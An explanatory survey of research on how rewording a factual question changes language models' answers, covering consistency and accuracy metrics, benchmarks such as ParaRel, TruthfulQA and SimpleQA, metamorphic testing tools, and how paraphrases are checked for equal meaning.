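# Measuring how sensitive the truthfulness of language models is to wording

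## What does it mean for truthfulness to depend on wording?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or word fragment at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. People use such models to answer factual questions, and researchers check how often the answers are true by putting a fixed list of questions to a model and grading what comes back. The grade can change when someone asks the same question in other words. Here is how that might look for a question about the Scottish painter Anne Redpath, who died in Edinburgh:

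| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| In which city did the painter Anne Redpath die? | Edinburgh |
| In what city did the painter Anne Redpath pass away? | Edinburgh |
| The painter Anne Redpath's life ended in which city? | London |
| Which city was the painter Anne Redpath in when she died? | London |

The table is invented, but it closely resembles a published example. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model that gives Edinburgh as the place where Redpath passed away and London as the place where her life ended.

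Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's answers to factual questions are true, usually measured as the share of answers that a grader marks correct. For the Redpath question, that share is one half. Consistency means giving the same answer to every wording of a question, whether or not the answer is true. A model that answered "London" to all four wordings would be perfectly consistent, even though every answer would be wrong.

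Real models can be consistent but wrong, so a consistency figure is worth little without an accuracy figure. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, on who created the chat program Yahoo! Messenger. In all three phrasings they print, it answered "Microsoft", although the right answer is part of the product's name. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that a multilingual version of BERT was about as consistent in Japanese (55%) as in English (54%), but only 13% of its Japanese answers were right, compared with 37% of its English ones. This was partly because the model kept filling the blank with the same common, wrong word. Elazar and colleagues also scored a dummy program that always gives the most frequent answer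 for the type of fact in question, and it reached 100% consistency with 23.1% accuracy.

Confidence, meaning how sure a model is of its answer to one particular wording, is a separate matter. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They also put each question to the model 100 times in identical words, with the model choosing its words partly at random, and counted how often the most frequent answer came up. Accuracy rose with both measures, though the percentages the models stated were consistently too high. Neither measure involves a second wording, so a model could answer "Edinburgh" in 95 of 100 runs of the first wording above and "London" in 95 of 100 runs of the third, and appear confident both times.

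A change between correct and incorrect from one wording of a question to another is a flip. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) sets flips apart from ordinary ignorance, on the ground that a model which answers the original question correctly and then fails on a paraphrase may well have the fact stored somewhere. (It may also have guessed.)

### Which changes alter the question

Researchers call any change to the input a perturbation if it is meant to leave the correct answer the same. The literature covers many kinds of perturbation, and some of them do change the correct answer.

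| Change | Example | Same question afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, punctuation | A missing full stop | Yes |
| Prompt template (the instructions and layout around the question) | "Answer briefly" above the question | Usually, unless the instructions change what counts as a good answer |
| Paraphrase of the question | "die" becomes "pass away" | Yes, if it asks for exactly the same fact |
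| Order of answer options | Edinburgh moves from A to C | Yes, unless an option refers to another ("both of the above") |
| Multiple choice instead of a free answer | Four cities to pick from | No, the task is different |
| The fact as part of a longer request | "Write a short life of Anne Redpath" | No, the task is different |

Changes that preserve a question's meaning can still affect a model's accuracy. When Fierro and Søgaard removed the full stop from the end of their test sentences, the English BERT model's accuracy fell from 39% to 32%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to prompt formatting changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

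Changing a prompt template can change the task as well as the wording. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put the same 817 questions to the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, using several templates. With the default template, which contained a handful of ordinary trivia questions and their answers, 20.4% of the model's answers were true. The share was 12.5% when the template contained sample answers in the manner of a conspiracy theorist, and 58.1% when it included instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This last template changed the task, because Lin and colleagues count "no comment" as a true answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% with the default template to 21.4% with the cautious one, so most of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that told the reader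 little or nothing.

A paraphrase can slightly change what a question asks for. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" is a correct answer, and so is the name of the law firm where they both worked, so their question writers had to specify "which city" or "which company". Similarly, "Where did Anne Redpath die?" is not quite a rewording of the questions in the table above, since "in Scotland" would answer it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives a workable rule in its instructions for writing paraphrases: "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions". A paraphrase set consists of one question and the rewordings of it that have passed a check for equal meaning.

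Multiple-choice questions remove much of the difficulty, but also much of the variation. Faghih and colleagues object that having the model favour one answer on a list limits how far its output can vary. Longer requests leave more room for variation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to the same factual questions asked alone and within a complex query, and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it, then get it wrong in a passage about his life. This is a real weakness, but it is not a pure effect of wording, because the two requests differ in other ways too.

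### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The tester takes each question as its author worded it, puts it in a prompt template, has the model answer, and has the answer graded. The score is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly.

The generating step, known as decoding, needs some explanation, because it decides whether a model can contradict itself without any change of wording. At each point in its answer the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same input should always yield the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is: if $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token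 $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the chance of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high $T$ evens out the chances and a low $T$ concentrates them on the favourite. Testers describe greedy decoding as temperature zero.

Suppose the model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 50% and "London" 45% after the first Redpath wording, and the figures are reversed after the third. With sampling at temperature 1, both cities would turn up in repeated runs of either wording, and it would take many runs to notice that the wording mattered. With greedy decoding, the first wording always yields Edinburgh and the third always yields London. Studies of wording favour greedy decoding because it removes random variation between runs, but it also makes a shift of five percentage points look like a complete change of answer.

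Answers can be graded by people, by matching their text against a reference answer, or by a model grader, a language model that judges whether another model's answer is correct.

Standard benchmarks go through this procedure once per question, with one wording. One obvious reason is that ten wordings mean ten times as many answers to generate and grade, and somebody has to check that all ten ask the same thing. Using the same wording also keeps results comparable, which is why Lin and colleagues recommend that others reuse their prompts and settings. The problem is also easy to miss in an average score. If a rewording turns twelve right answers wrong and eleven wrong answers right, the score changes by only one question. Faghih and colleagues saw this pattern in 13 models. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, while the grades of up to 23% of the questions changed.

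### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Much of the evidence on wording comes from two benchmarks that test for different kinds of error.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that target common misconceptions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that a model is likely to produce because they appear so often in its training text. They tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them first. The best model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. In the main version of the test, the model writes a full sentence, decoded greedily, and people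 grade it. In the multiple-choice version, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each true and false reference answer, rather than having it pick a letter. The score is the share of that probability that falls on the true answers.

Lin and colleagues also ran an early test of wording. They reasoned that if a false answer comes from a widespread misconception, a paraphrase of the question should produce the same false answer. They generated paraphrases automatically, edited them by hand to keep the meaning, and found that the models' scores did not change substantially. For example, GPT-3 said that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds under both phrasings. The stable scores support their claim that odd syntax did not cause the false answers. They do not show that individual answers stayed the same, because the comparison was between averages.

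SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, consists of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered it independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The writers also kept only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. A model grader then sorts each answer to be tested into one of three classes:

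- correct, if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it;
- incorrect, if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge;
- not attempted, if it neither gives the reference answer in full nor contradicts it.

The third class can change which model ranks as more truthful. In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and left 1.0% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35.0% unattempted. GPT-4o is ahead by share of correct answers, but under the TruthfulQA rule, which counts declining as truthful, Claude would score about 64% and GPT-4o about 39%. It is therefore safer to take truthfulness as the share graded correct and to report declined answers separately. Rewording a question may also change a model's response from a wrong answer to no answer, which a two-way grade cannot show.

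*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that current models score too high on it to be told apart. Haas, Yona and colleagues also found wrong reference answers and heavy repetition in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and cut it down to a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. In September 2025, the best model they tested on this set, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.

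### Where the measurement came from

The systematic study of how wording affects factual answers goes back to ParaRel, a test set that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, earlier models that learn by filling in blanks and do not hold conversations, so ParaRel consists of sentences with a gap. It covers 38 relations, such as "was born in" or "is the capital of", with two to twenty phrasings for each and 328 in total. The tester inserts the same subject, such as a person whose birthplace is on record, into every phrasing of a relation, and the model fills the gap from a list of possible answers of the right type.

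Consistency is the share of pairs of phrasings for which the model gives the same answer. A fact with $n$ phrasings yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The four Redpath wordings make six pairs, of which two agree, so the score is 33%. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large filled in Amsterdam after "was born in", Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg in a sentence that called him a person born in the missing place. Amsterdam is correct, but all three answers differ, so the score is 0%. The Yahoo! Messenger answers score 100%. Elazar and colleagues computed consistency only for the 31 relations with one correct answer per subject, since a country can have several neighbours and two different answers about its borders may both be true.

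BERT-large was the most consistent model, with answers that agreed for 61.1% of pairs of phrasings. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard phrasing and right in every phrasing for 29.5% of facts. Agreement varied widely by relation, at 92% for capitals and 44% for ownership. These figures describe small models that people no longer use to look up facts, and the list of permitted answers made the task easier than an open question.

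Several groups later rebuilt the test. Fierro and Søgaard translated it into 45 more languages and found consistency lower in almost all of them than in English. Hagström and colleagues removed entries that broke the one-answer rule, such as a games console listed under both Sony and Nintendo, and ran the cleaned version on newer models. The largest LLaMA model, released by Meta in 2023, reached 71%, against 60% for BERT-large on the same data. They also noticed that some phrasings were poor English ("died at Edinburgh") and that this affected the consistency of every model they tested, so ParaRel partly measured how models react to clumsy sentences. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) considered ParaRel too small and its phrasings too alike, so they had GPT-3.5 write a larger set, ParaTrex, with 1,526 phrasings for 40 relations.

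Faghih and colleagues use whole questions instead of sentences with gaps, taking them from benchmarks that include SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. They have a model paraphrase each question, and they discard any paraphrase that fails either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. The tested models answer freely, without a list of permitted answers, under deterministic decoding. Each answer to a factual question is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted.

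## How can answers be tested by comparing them with each other?

Faghih and colleagues could grade every answer because their benchmarks came with reference answers, but most questions people ask a model have none. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and they call it the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of checking whether an output is right, and many programs have no oracle that is easy to use. For example, to check the output of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a road network with a million junctions, a tester would have to find the shortest route, which is what the program was meant to do.

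Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks a program without known correct answers by comparing its outputs with each other. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. A tester who gets 412 km in one direction and 398 km in the other knows that the program has made a mistake, without knowing the true distance. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote, found 70 studies that apply the method to language models. The method is attractive because new questions cost almost nothing to produce, while labelling them correctly is expensive.

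### What a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a change in the input to a requirement on the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the model, the $x$'s are inputs, $R_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $R_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For rewording, $R_i$ is "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and $R_o$ is "$f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ are the same". The tester derives a follow-up input from a source input, runs the model on both and records a violation if $R_i$ holds and $R_o$ does not. Zheng and colleagues use a looser definition in which the tester may also use the model's first output to build the follow-up input.

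Different relations put different demands on the same fact. Suppose a model has to say whether the statement "Edinburgh lies north of London" is true:

| Relation | Follow-up statement | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Edinburgh is further north than London. | Same |
| Negation | Edinburgh does not lie north of London. | Opposite |
| Swapping the two sides | London lies north of Edinburgh. | Opposite, unless the cities are level |
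| Logical equivalence | Any city that does not lie north of London is not Edinburgh. | Same |

Swapping the names in a statement works as a test only if the tester knows whether the relation holds in both directions. "Lies north of" never does and "is near" always does, but "admires" may or may not, so the truth of "Anna admires Ben" doesn't determine whether "Ben admires Anna" is true.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on testing language software. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent, and the next largest group requires them to differ. For example, repeating the question mark should not change an answer, but replacing "before" with "after" should. A few relations require a shift in a particular direction. For instance, a program that rates the emotional tone of a sentence should rate the tone as stronger if an exclamation mark replaces a full stop.

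### Checking an answer against the model that gave it

Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built a hallucination detector called MetaQA that uses nothing except the model under test. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence.
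2. The same model rewrites that sentence into several that mean the same (synonym mutations) and several that deny it (antonym mutations).
3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each rewritten sentence is true, replying "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. A reply that conflicts with the original answer scores 1, meaning a "No" to a synonym mutation or a "Yes" to an antonym mutation. A reply that fits scores 0, and "Not sure" scores 0.5. The average is the hallucination score, and MetaQA flags the original answer if the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

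In one example, the model was asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, and it answered with the popular myth of about 10%. It then rejected restatements of its own answer, such as "On average, humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity". The hallucination score was 0.75. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier detector that asks the same question repeatedly and checks for disagreement, gave only 0.2 because the model kept repeating the myth.

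The example also contains a mistake. One of the supposed denials restated the myth that 90% of the brain goes unused. "No" is the right reply, but the scoring rule counts it in favour of the false answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that double negations sometimes appeared among the mutations and could distort their results.

MetaQA was tested on four models with 1,582 questions from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. The results are given as precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall, the share of false answers that are flagged. For GPT-4o, averaged over the three benchmarks, MetaQA had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50, compared with 0.63 and 0.31 for SelfCheckGPT. For the weaker GPT-3.5, MetaQA had a higher recall of 0.69 but a lower precision of 0.62.

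On TruthfulQA alone, GPT-4o gave false answers to about 18% of the 817 questions, or roughly 147. MetaQA had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.46, so it detected about 67 of the false answers, missed about 80, and wrongly flagged about two dozen true ones. It clearly improved on SelfCheckGPT, which detected 22% of the false answers, but it is still far from reliable. In the tests with GPT-3.5, MetaQA also used about sixteen times as many tokens as answering the question.

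MetaQA's scores don't isolate sensitivity to wording, because the task also changes from producing an answer to judging a finished sentence. If the model produces the brain myth and then rejects it, it may do so because judging is easier than producing, rather than because the wording changed.

*Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DrHall, a detector based on the idea that false answers are less stable than true ones. DrHall has the model answer the question again by other routes and looks for disagreement. According to Zheng and colleagues, it uses six basic relations and three combined ones, which include having the model reason step by step, answer in several languages or draw on outside information. A vote among the answers can then correct the original answer as well as flag it. DrHall outperformed existing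 methods on three datasets covering natural language and program code. The same caution applies here, because step-by-step reasoning and outside information can both make a model more accurate, so a changed answer may just be better informed.

### How many alarms are false

A violation is evidence of a fault only if the follow-up input is what the tester intended. Hyun and colleagues applied 13 relations to six language tasks with METAL, a testing framework they published in 2024, but did not check by hand how many of the violations were genuine. Cho and colleagues did this check for a larger tool, LLMorph, which covers 36 relations.

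They ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model, with four tasks:

- answering questions about a given passage;
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another;
- sentiment analysis, or rating how positive a text is;
- relation extraction, or saying how two things named in a text are related.

All four tasks supply the text that the model needs, so the results show more about sensitivity to wording in general than about whether a model recalls facts correctly. The instructions stayed fixed and only the text changed. Simple programs made the easy changes, such as typos, and Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases. A small language model scored how close two free-form answers were in meaning, and answers that scored above 0.8 counted as the same.

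Across about 561,000 tests, the average violation rate was 18%. By task, it ranged from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction. Paraphrasing led to violations in 17% of tests. Running the same text twice led to violations in 10%, so paraphrasing can't account for all of the 17%, although the two figures mix the four tasks in different proportions. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two names in a one-way relation, where the model should have given the opposite relation. Swapping names in a symmetrical relation led to violations in only 6% of tests.

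Because the datasets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could compare each result with an ordinary check of the first answer:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The 11% are cases that an ordinary test would have passed, because the model answered the original input correctly and the problem appeared only with the follow-up. The 27% are errors that the metamorphic test missed. The gap was wider for question answering, where the relation still held about seven times out of eight when the first answer was wrong.

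Cho, Ruberto and Terragni then examined 967 violations themselves, drawing up to three from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults. If that share held for all violations, the 18% violation rate would fall to about 11%. This correction is rough because their sample gave rare violations the same weight as common ones.

Bad rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, the tool was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" but changed "capital" to "apitpul", which made the question almost unintelligible. Other false alarms occurred because the tool compared outputs incorrectly. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparison failed to match "unknown" with another reply that meant the same thing. In relation extraction, the tool could treat "son" and "successor" as contradictory, although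 both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I.

Repeating the test does little to weed out false alarms. When Cho and colleagues reran the violations nine more times, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run. The figure was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad rewrite, presumably because the question stays garbled however often it is asked. Somebody has to check the rewrites themselves, which is a separate problem.

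### Relations taken from logic

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid bad rewrites by changing a statement's logical form before its wording. In each test problem, the model must say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, given a set of premises. Each problem comes with a translation into first-order logic, a formal language for statements built from terms such as "all", "some", "not" and "if". A program applies a law of logic to the formula, and a language model turns the result back into English.

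One of their premises is that all social media applications have chat features or video features. Writing $S$ for "is a social media application", $C$ for "has chat features" and $V$ for "has video features", the step is

$$\forall x\,(S(x) \to (C(x) \lor V(x))) \;\equiv\; \forall x\,(\neg S(x) \lor C(x) \lor V(x))$$

In English, the second formula means that every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features. The law guarantees that the two formulas are equivalent, so only the translation back into English can introduce an error.

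LGMT has 20 relations of this kind in four groups. Zhou and colleagues tried them on six models, using 3,091 pairs of problems:

| What changes | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logical form | "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.8% |
| Names | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| Arrangement of the premises | Two premises change places | 16.3% |
| Conclusion | "Or five times five equals one" follows the original conclusion | 33.8% |

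Overall violation rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Newer versions have since replaced several of the six models.

Zhou and colleagues report that 1.4% of the violations were false alarms, compared with 38% in LLMorph's sample, but the two audits differ. For LGMT, GPT-5.4 screened 360 violations for changes of meaning and flagged 54. People then checked those 54 and confirmed five false alarms. Nobody read the other 306, so the 1.4% figure depends on how well GPT-5.4 detected changes of meaning.

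A model that commits these violations has made a logical error, but it would not necessarily be as unstable under ordinary rewording, such as replacing "die" with "pass away". Adding "or five times five equals one" leaves the logic of a conclusion intact, but it would puzzle most human readers. Replacing meaningful words with letters removes the everyday associations that help people reason.

### The same false answer every time

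A model's answers can satisfy every relation in the first table and still all be wrong. For example, a model that consistently places London north of Edinburgh would judge "Edinburgh lies north of London" to be false, along with the rewording and the logical equivalent. It would judge the negation and the swapped statement to be true.

The method's central limit, as Zheng and colleagues note, is that a test of consistent meaning will miss a model that confidently gives the same false answer in every wording. Models are likely to repeat common misconceptions in this way, as Lin and colleagues expected when they paraphrased TruthfulQA, and MetaQA missed more than half of GPT-4o's false answers on that benchmark. Adding more relations helps only if the model's false beliefs are inconsistent somewhere.

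Detecting a falsehood that a model states consistently requires information from outside the model. *MetaRAG* (2025) tests systems that look up documents before answering. It splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each one with synonyms and antonyms, and checks the rewrites against the retrieved documents, which should support the synonym versions and contradict the antonym versions. If the documents are right, this exposes a false claim however often the model repeats it. *Drowzee* (2024) collects facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses rules of logic to derive more. For instance, if Edinburgh lies north of London, then London lies south of Edinburgh. The correct answer to each derived question is therefore known. The six models tested hallucinated at rates between 24.7% and 59.8%.

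With an answer key, a pair of questions that should have the same answer can turn out in three ways. The model may be right both times, give the same wrong answer both times, or give two different answers. Zhou and colleagues had labels for their logic problems, and their figures for the six models divide up as follows:

| Model | Stable truth | Stable error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
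| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 13.9% | 29.4% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.4% | 22.2% | 25.4% |

A tester without the answer key would see only the last column, but that is enough to calculate a minimum error rate. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, so if a share $v$ of the pairs disagree, at least $v/2$ of all the answers must be wrong. For GPT-5.2 that minimum is about 13%, while according to the labels the model got 27% of the original problems wrong.

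The violations in the last column are also a poor guide to which model is better. DeepSeek Reasoner was right both times slightly more often than o4-mini, but o4-mini had clearly fewer violations because more of its mistakes were consistent.

Comparing two sets of instructions for a single model can mislead in the same way. The figures in the table come from prompts that told the models to reason step by step. When Zhou and colleagues left that instruction out, DeepSeek Reasoner's answers were more consistent, largely because it repeated more of its mistakes. Its violation rate was nearly nine points lower, at 20.7%, but its share of stable truth was also lower, at 49.9%, and its share of stable error was more than twice as high, at 29.4%.

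## When do two wordings ask the same question?

A tester who reports that a model changed its answer is also claiming that the question stayed the same. That claim can be wrong, and bad rewrites were the most common cause of LLMorph's false alarms. It can also be hard to check, because researchers use at least four criteria for whether two wordings ask the same question, and a pair can meet one criterion but not another.

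The loosest criterion is that both wordings have the same correct answer. A stricter one is that they ask for the same information. A third is that each wording entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For questions, the closest equivalent is that a full answer to one always answers the other. Both directions need checking because a full answer to "On what date did Anne Redpath die?" also answers "In what year did Anne Redpath die?", but the year does not give the date.

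The fourth criterion is that both wordings measure the same thing. Kishore's tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), treats a rewording that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument. In a similar check for *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether the two grading instructions in each pair required the same evaluation task.

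| Pair | Same correct answer | Same information requested | Entailment both ways | Same thing measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" / "What is the largest city in France?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sum about someone with "five pen pals" who "stopped writing to two" / the same sum about "the remaining 3" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "In which city did Anne Redpath die?" / "In which city did Anne Redpath join the choir invisible?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

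The pen-pal example comes from *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes an audit of 400 model-written paraphrases. The original question requires a subtraction, and the paraphrase gives the result, so the question becomes easier although its answer stays the same. The idiom in the last row makes its question harder for reasons unrelated to painters. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned the fact should leave out the idiom, but one who wants to know whether users get the right answer however they phrase the question might keep it.

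### One validation procedure, step by step

Faghih and colleagues combine several of these criteria:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrites the question several times. Each request includes a hint about structure (such as reordering the clauses) or tone (such as formal, casual or inquisitive).
2. A program removes near-copies. It divides the number of words the two versions share by the length of the shorter one, and keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8.
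3. GPT-4.1-mini reads both versions and replies YES or NO. Its instructions ask whether the two have the same meaning, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other.
4. A smaller model scores entailment in each direction. The threshold is 0.75.

The word-overlap ceiling is strict enough to exclude the smallest rewordings, so the procedure tests only fairly thorough ones. For example, "In which city did the painter Anne Redpath die?" has nine words. Changing only "die" to "pass away" keeps eight of them, an overlap of 0.89, so the program would reject the paraphrase. If "which" also becomes "what", the overlap falls to 0.78 and the paraphrase passes.

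A weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini checks its own work in the third step. Faghih and colleagues therefore had five people judge whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the procedure on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. MATH-500 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, which are longer and so give a paraphraser more chances to make mistakes.

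They also tried a stricter version in which GPT-5 had to approve each paraphrase as well, which raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. They then recalculated the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. For GPT-3.5 it hardly moved, from 12.7% to 12.8%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for the weaker models, but for these two a third to a half of the measured instability disappeared. (The stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain some of the drop.)

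People also disagree when they judge paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases that two models had written under instructions such as changing only the prepositions or only substituting synonyms. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.76 for one model and 0.92 for the other on preposition changes, but only 0.23 and 0.16 on synonym changes. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the share of paraphrases that pass depends heavily on what annotators have to judge.

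### A looser criterion

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing a reader needs to find it. This criterion suits the typos and stray spaces that make up much of the test, since someone who types "captial" is still asking about the capital.

The paper reports that GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples containing typos, deleted function words, merged words or split words, and passed 99.8% of them. In the five it rejected, the damage affected something essential, such as a logical expression or a scientific constant. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

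Three annotators instead rated the quality of Brittlebench's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A high quality rating is weaker evidence than a "yes" when annotators are asked whether two wordings ask exactly the same thing. The 99.8% therefore does not show that Brittlebench's paraphrases are better than those of Faghih and colleagues, because it concerns other changes and an easier criterion.

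### What a few bad paraphrases can do

Suppose that a share $b$ of the paraphrases that pass the checks are bad. If good paraphrases flip the grade at a rate $f$ and bad ones at a rate $g$, the measured flip rate is

$$(1-b)f + bg$$

A value of 5% for $b$ is realistic. In *Hallucination-R1*, the model that checked paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions approved 87% of them, while people approved 83% in a sample of 100 questions. Even if the model had approved every paraphrase that people approved, about one in twenty of its approvals would be bad. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be lower or higher.

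| True flip rate | Measured, if half of the bad paraphrases flip the grade | Measured, if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

Bad paraphrases barely affect the results for an unstable model, but they can account for more than half of a stable model's measured flips. This makes the best models look closer to the others than they are. The distortion grows as models improve, because the 5% does not shrink with $f$.

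Bad paraphrases lower scores more when a model has to answer every wording of a question correctly. If each question has eight paraphrases and the 5% that are bad are spread at random, the share of questions with at least one bad paraphrase is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If half of the bad paraphrases led to a wrong grade, a model that knew every answer and gave it consistently would still fail 18% of the questions. In practice, bad paraphrases probably cluster in questions that are hard to reword, so fewer questions would be affected, but each would have more bad paraphrases.

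Some faults instead lower the measured sensitivity to wording. The audit of 400 paraphrases found 13 in which a number had changed, but it also found eight questions with rewordings that were identical character for character, so comparing them can't reveal any sensitivity.

### What a question takes for granted

Two wordings can request the same fact but differ in their presuppositions, which are the things a question takes for granted. "Why did Anne Redpath leave Edinburgh?" presupposes that she left, so if she never did, a truthful model has to say so instead of giving a reason. "Did Anne Redpath leave Edinburgh, and if so, why?" does not presuppose that she left.

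Emphasis shows which part of a question is in doubt. "Was it Anne Redpath who died in Edinburgh?" suggests that the person asking is unsure who died there, while "Was it in Edinburgh that Anne Redpath died?" suggests they are unsure where she died. The answer to both is "yes" in the same circumstances, but a helpful "no" would also name a person in the first case and a city in the second. Wording can also differ in implied context, which is what it suggests about the person asking and their purpose. Someone who asks what happens if you smash a mirror may be interested in glass or in superstition.

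Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested how implied context affects a very simple task. The user says "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims, using "believe" and 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "am certain" and "seriously doubt".

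The models were usually better at confirming the user's attitude when the claim was true. The size of this gap depended on the expression:

| Expression | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| "vaguely remember" | +50 points |
| "am certain" | +49 points |
| "believe" | +28 points |
| "seriously doubt" | −14 points |

Even changing a number in the prompt could affect accuracy. The five largest models got at least 73% right when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

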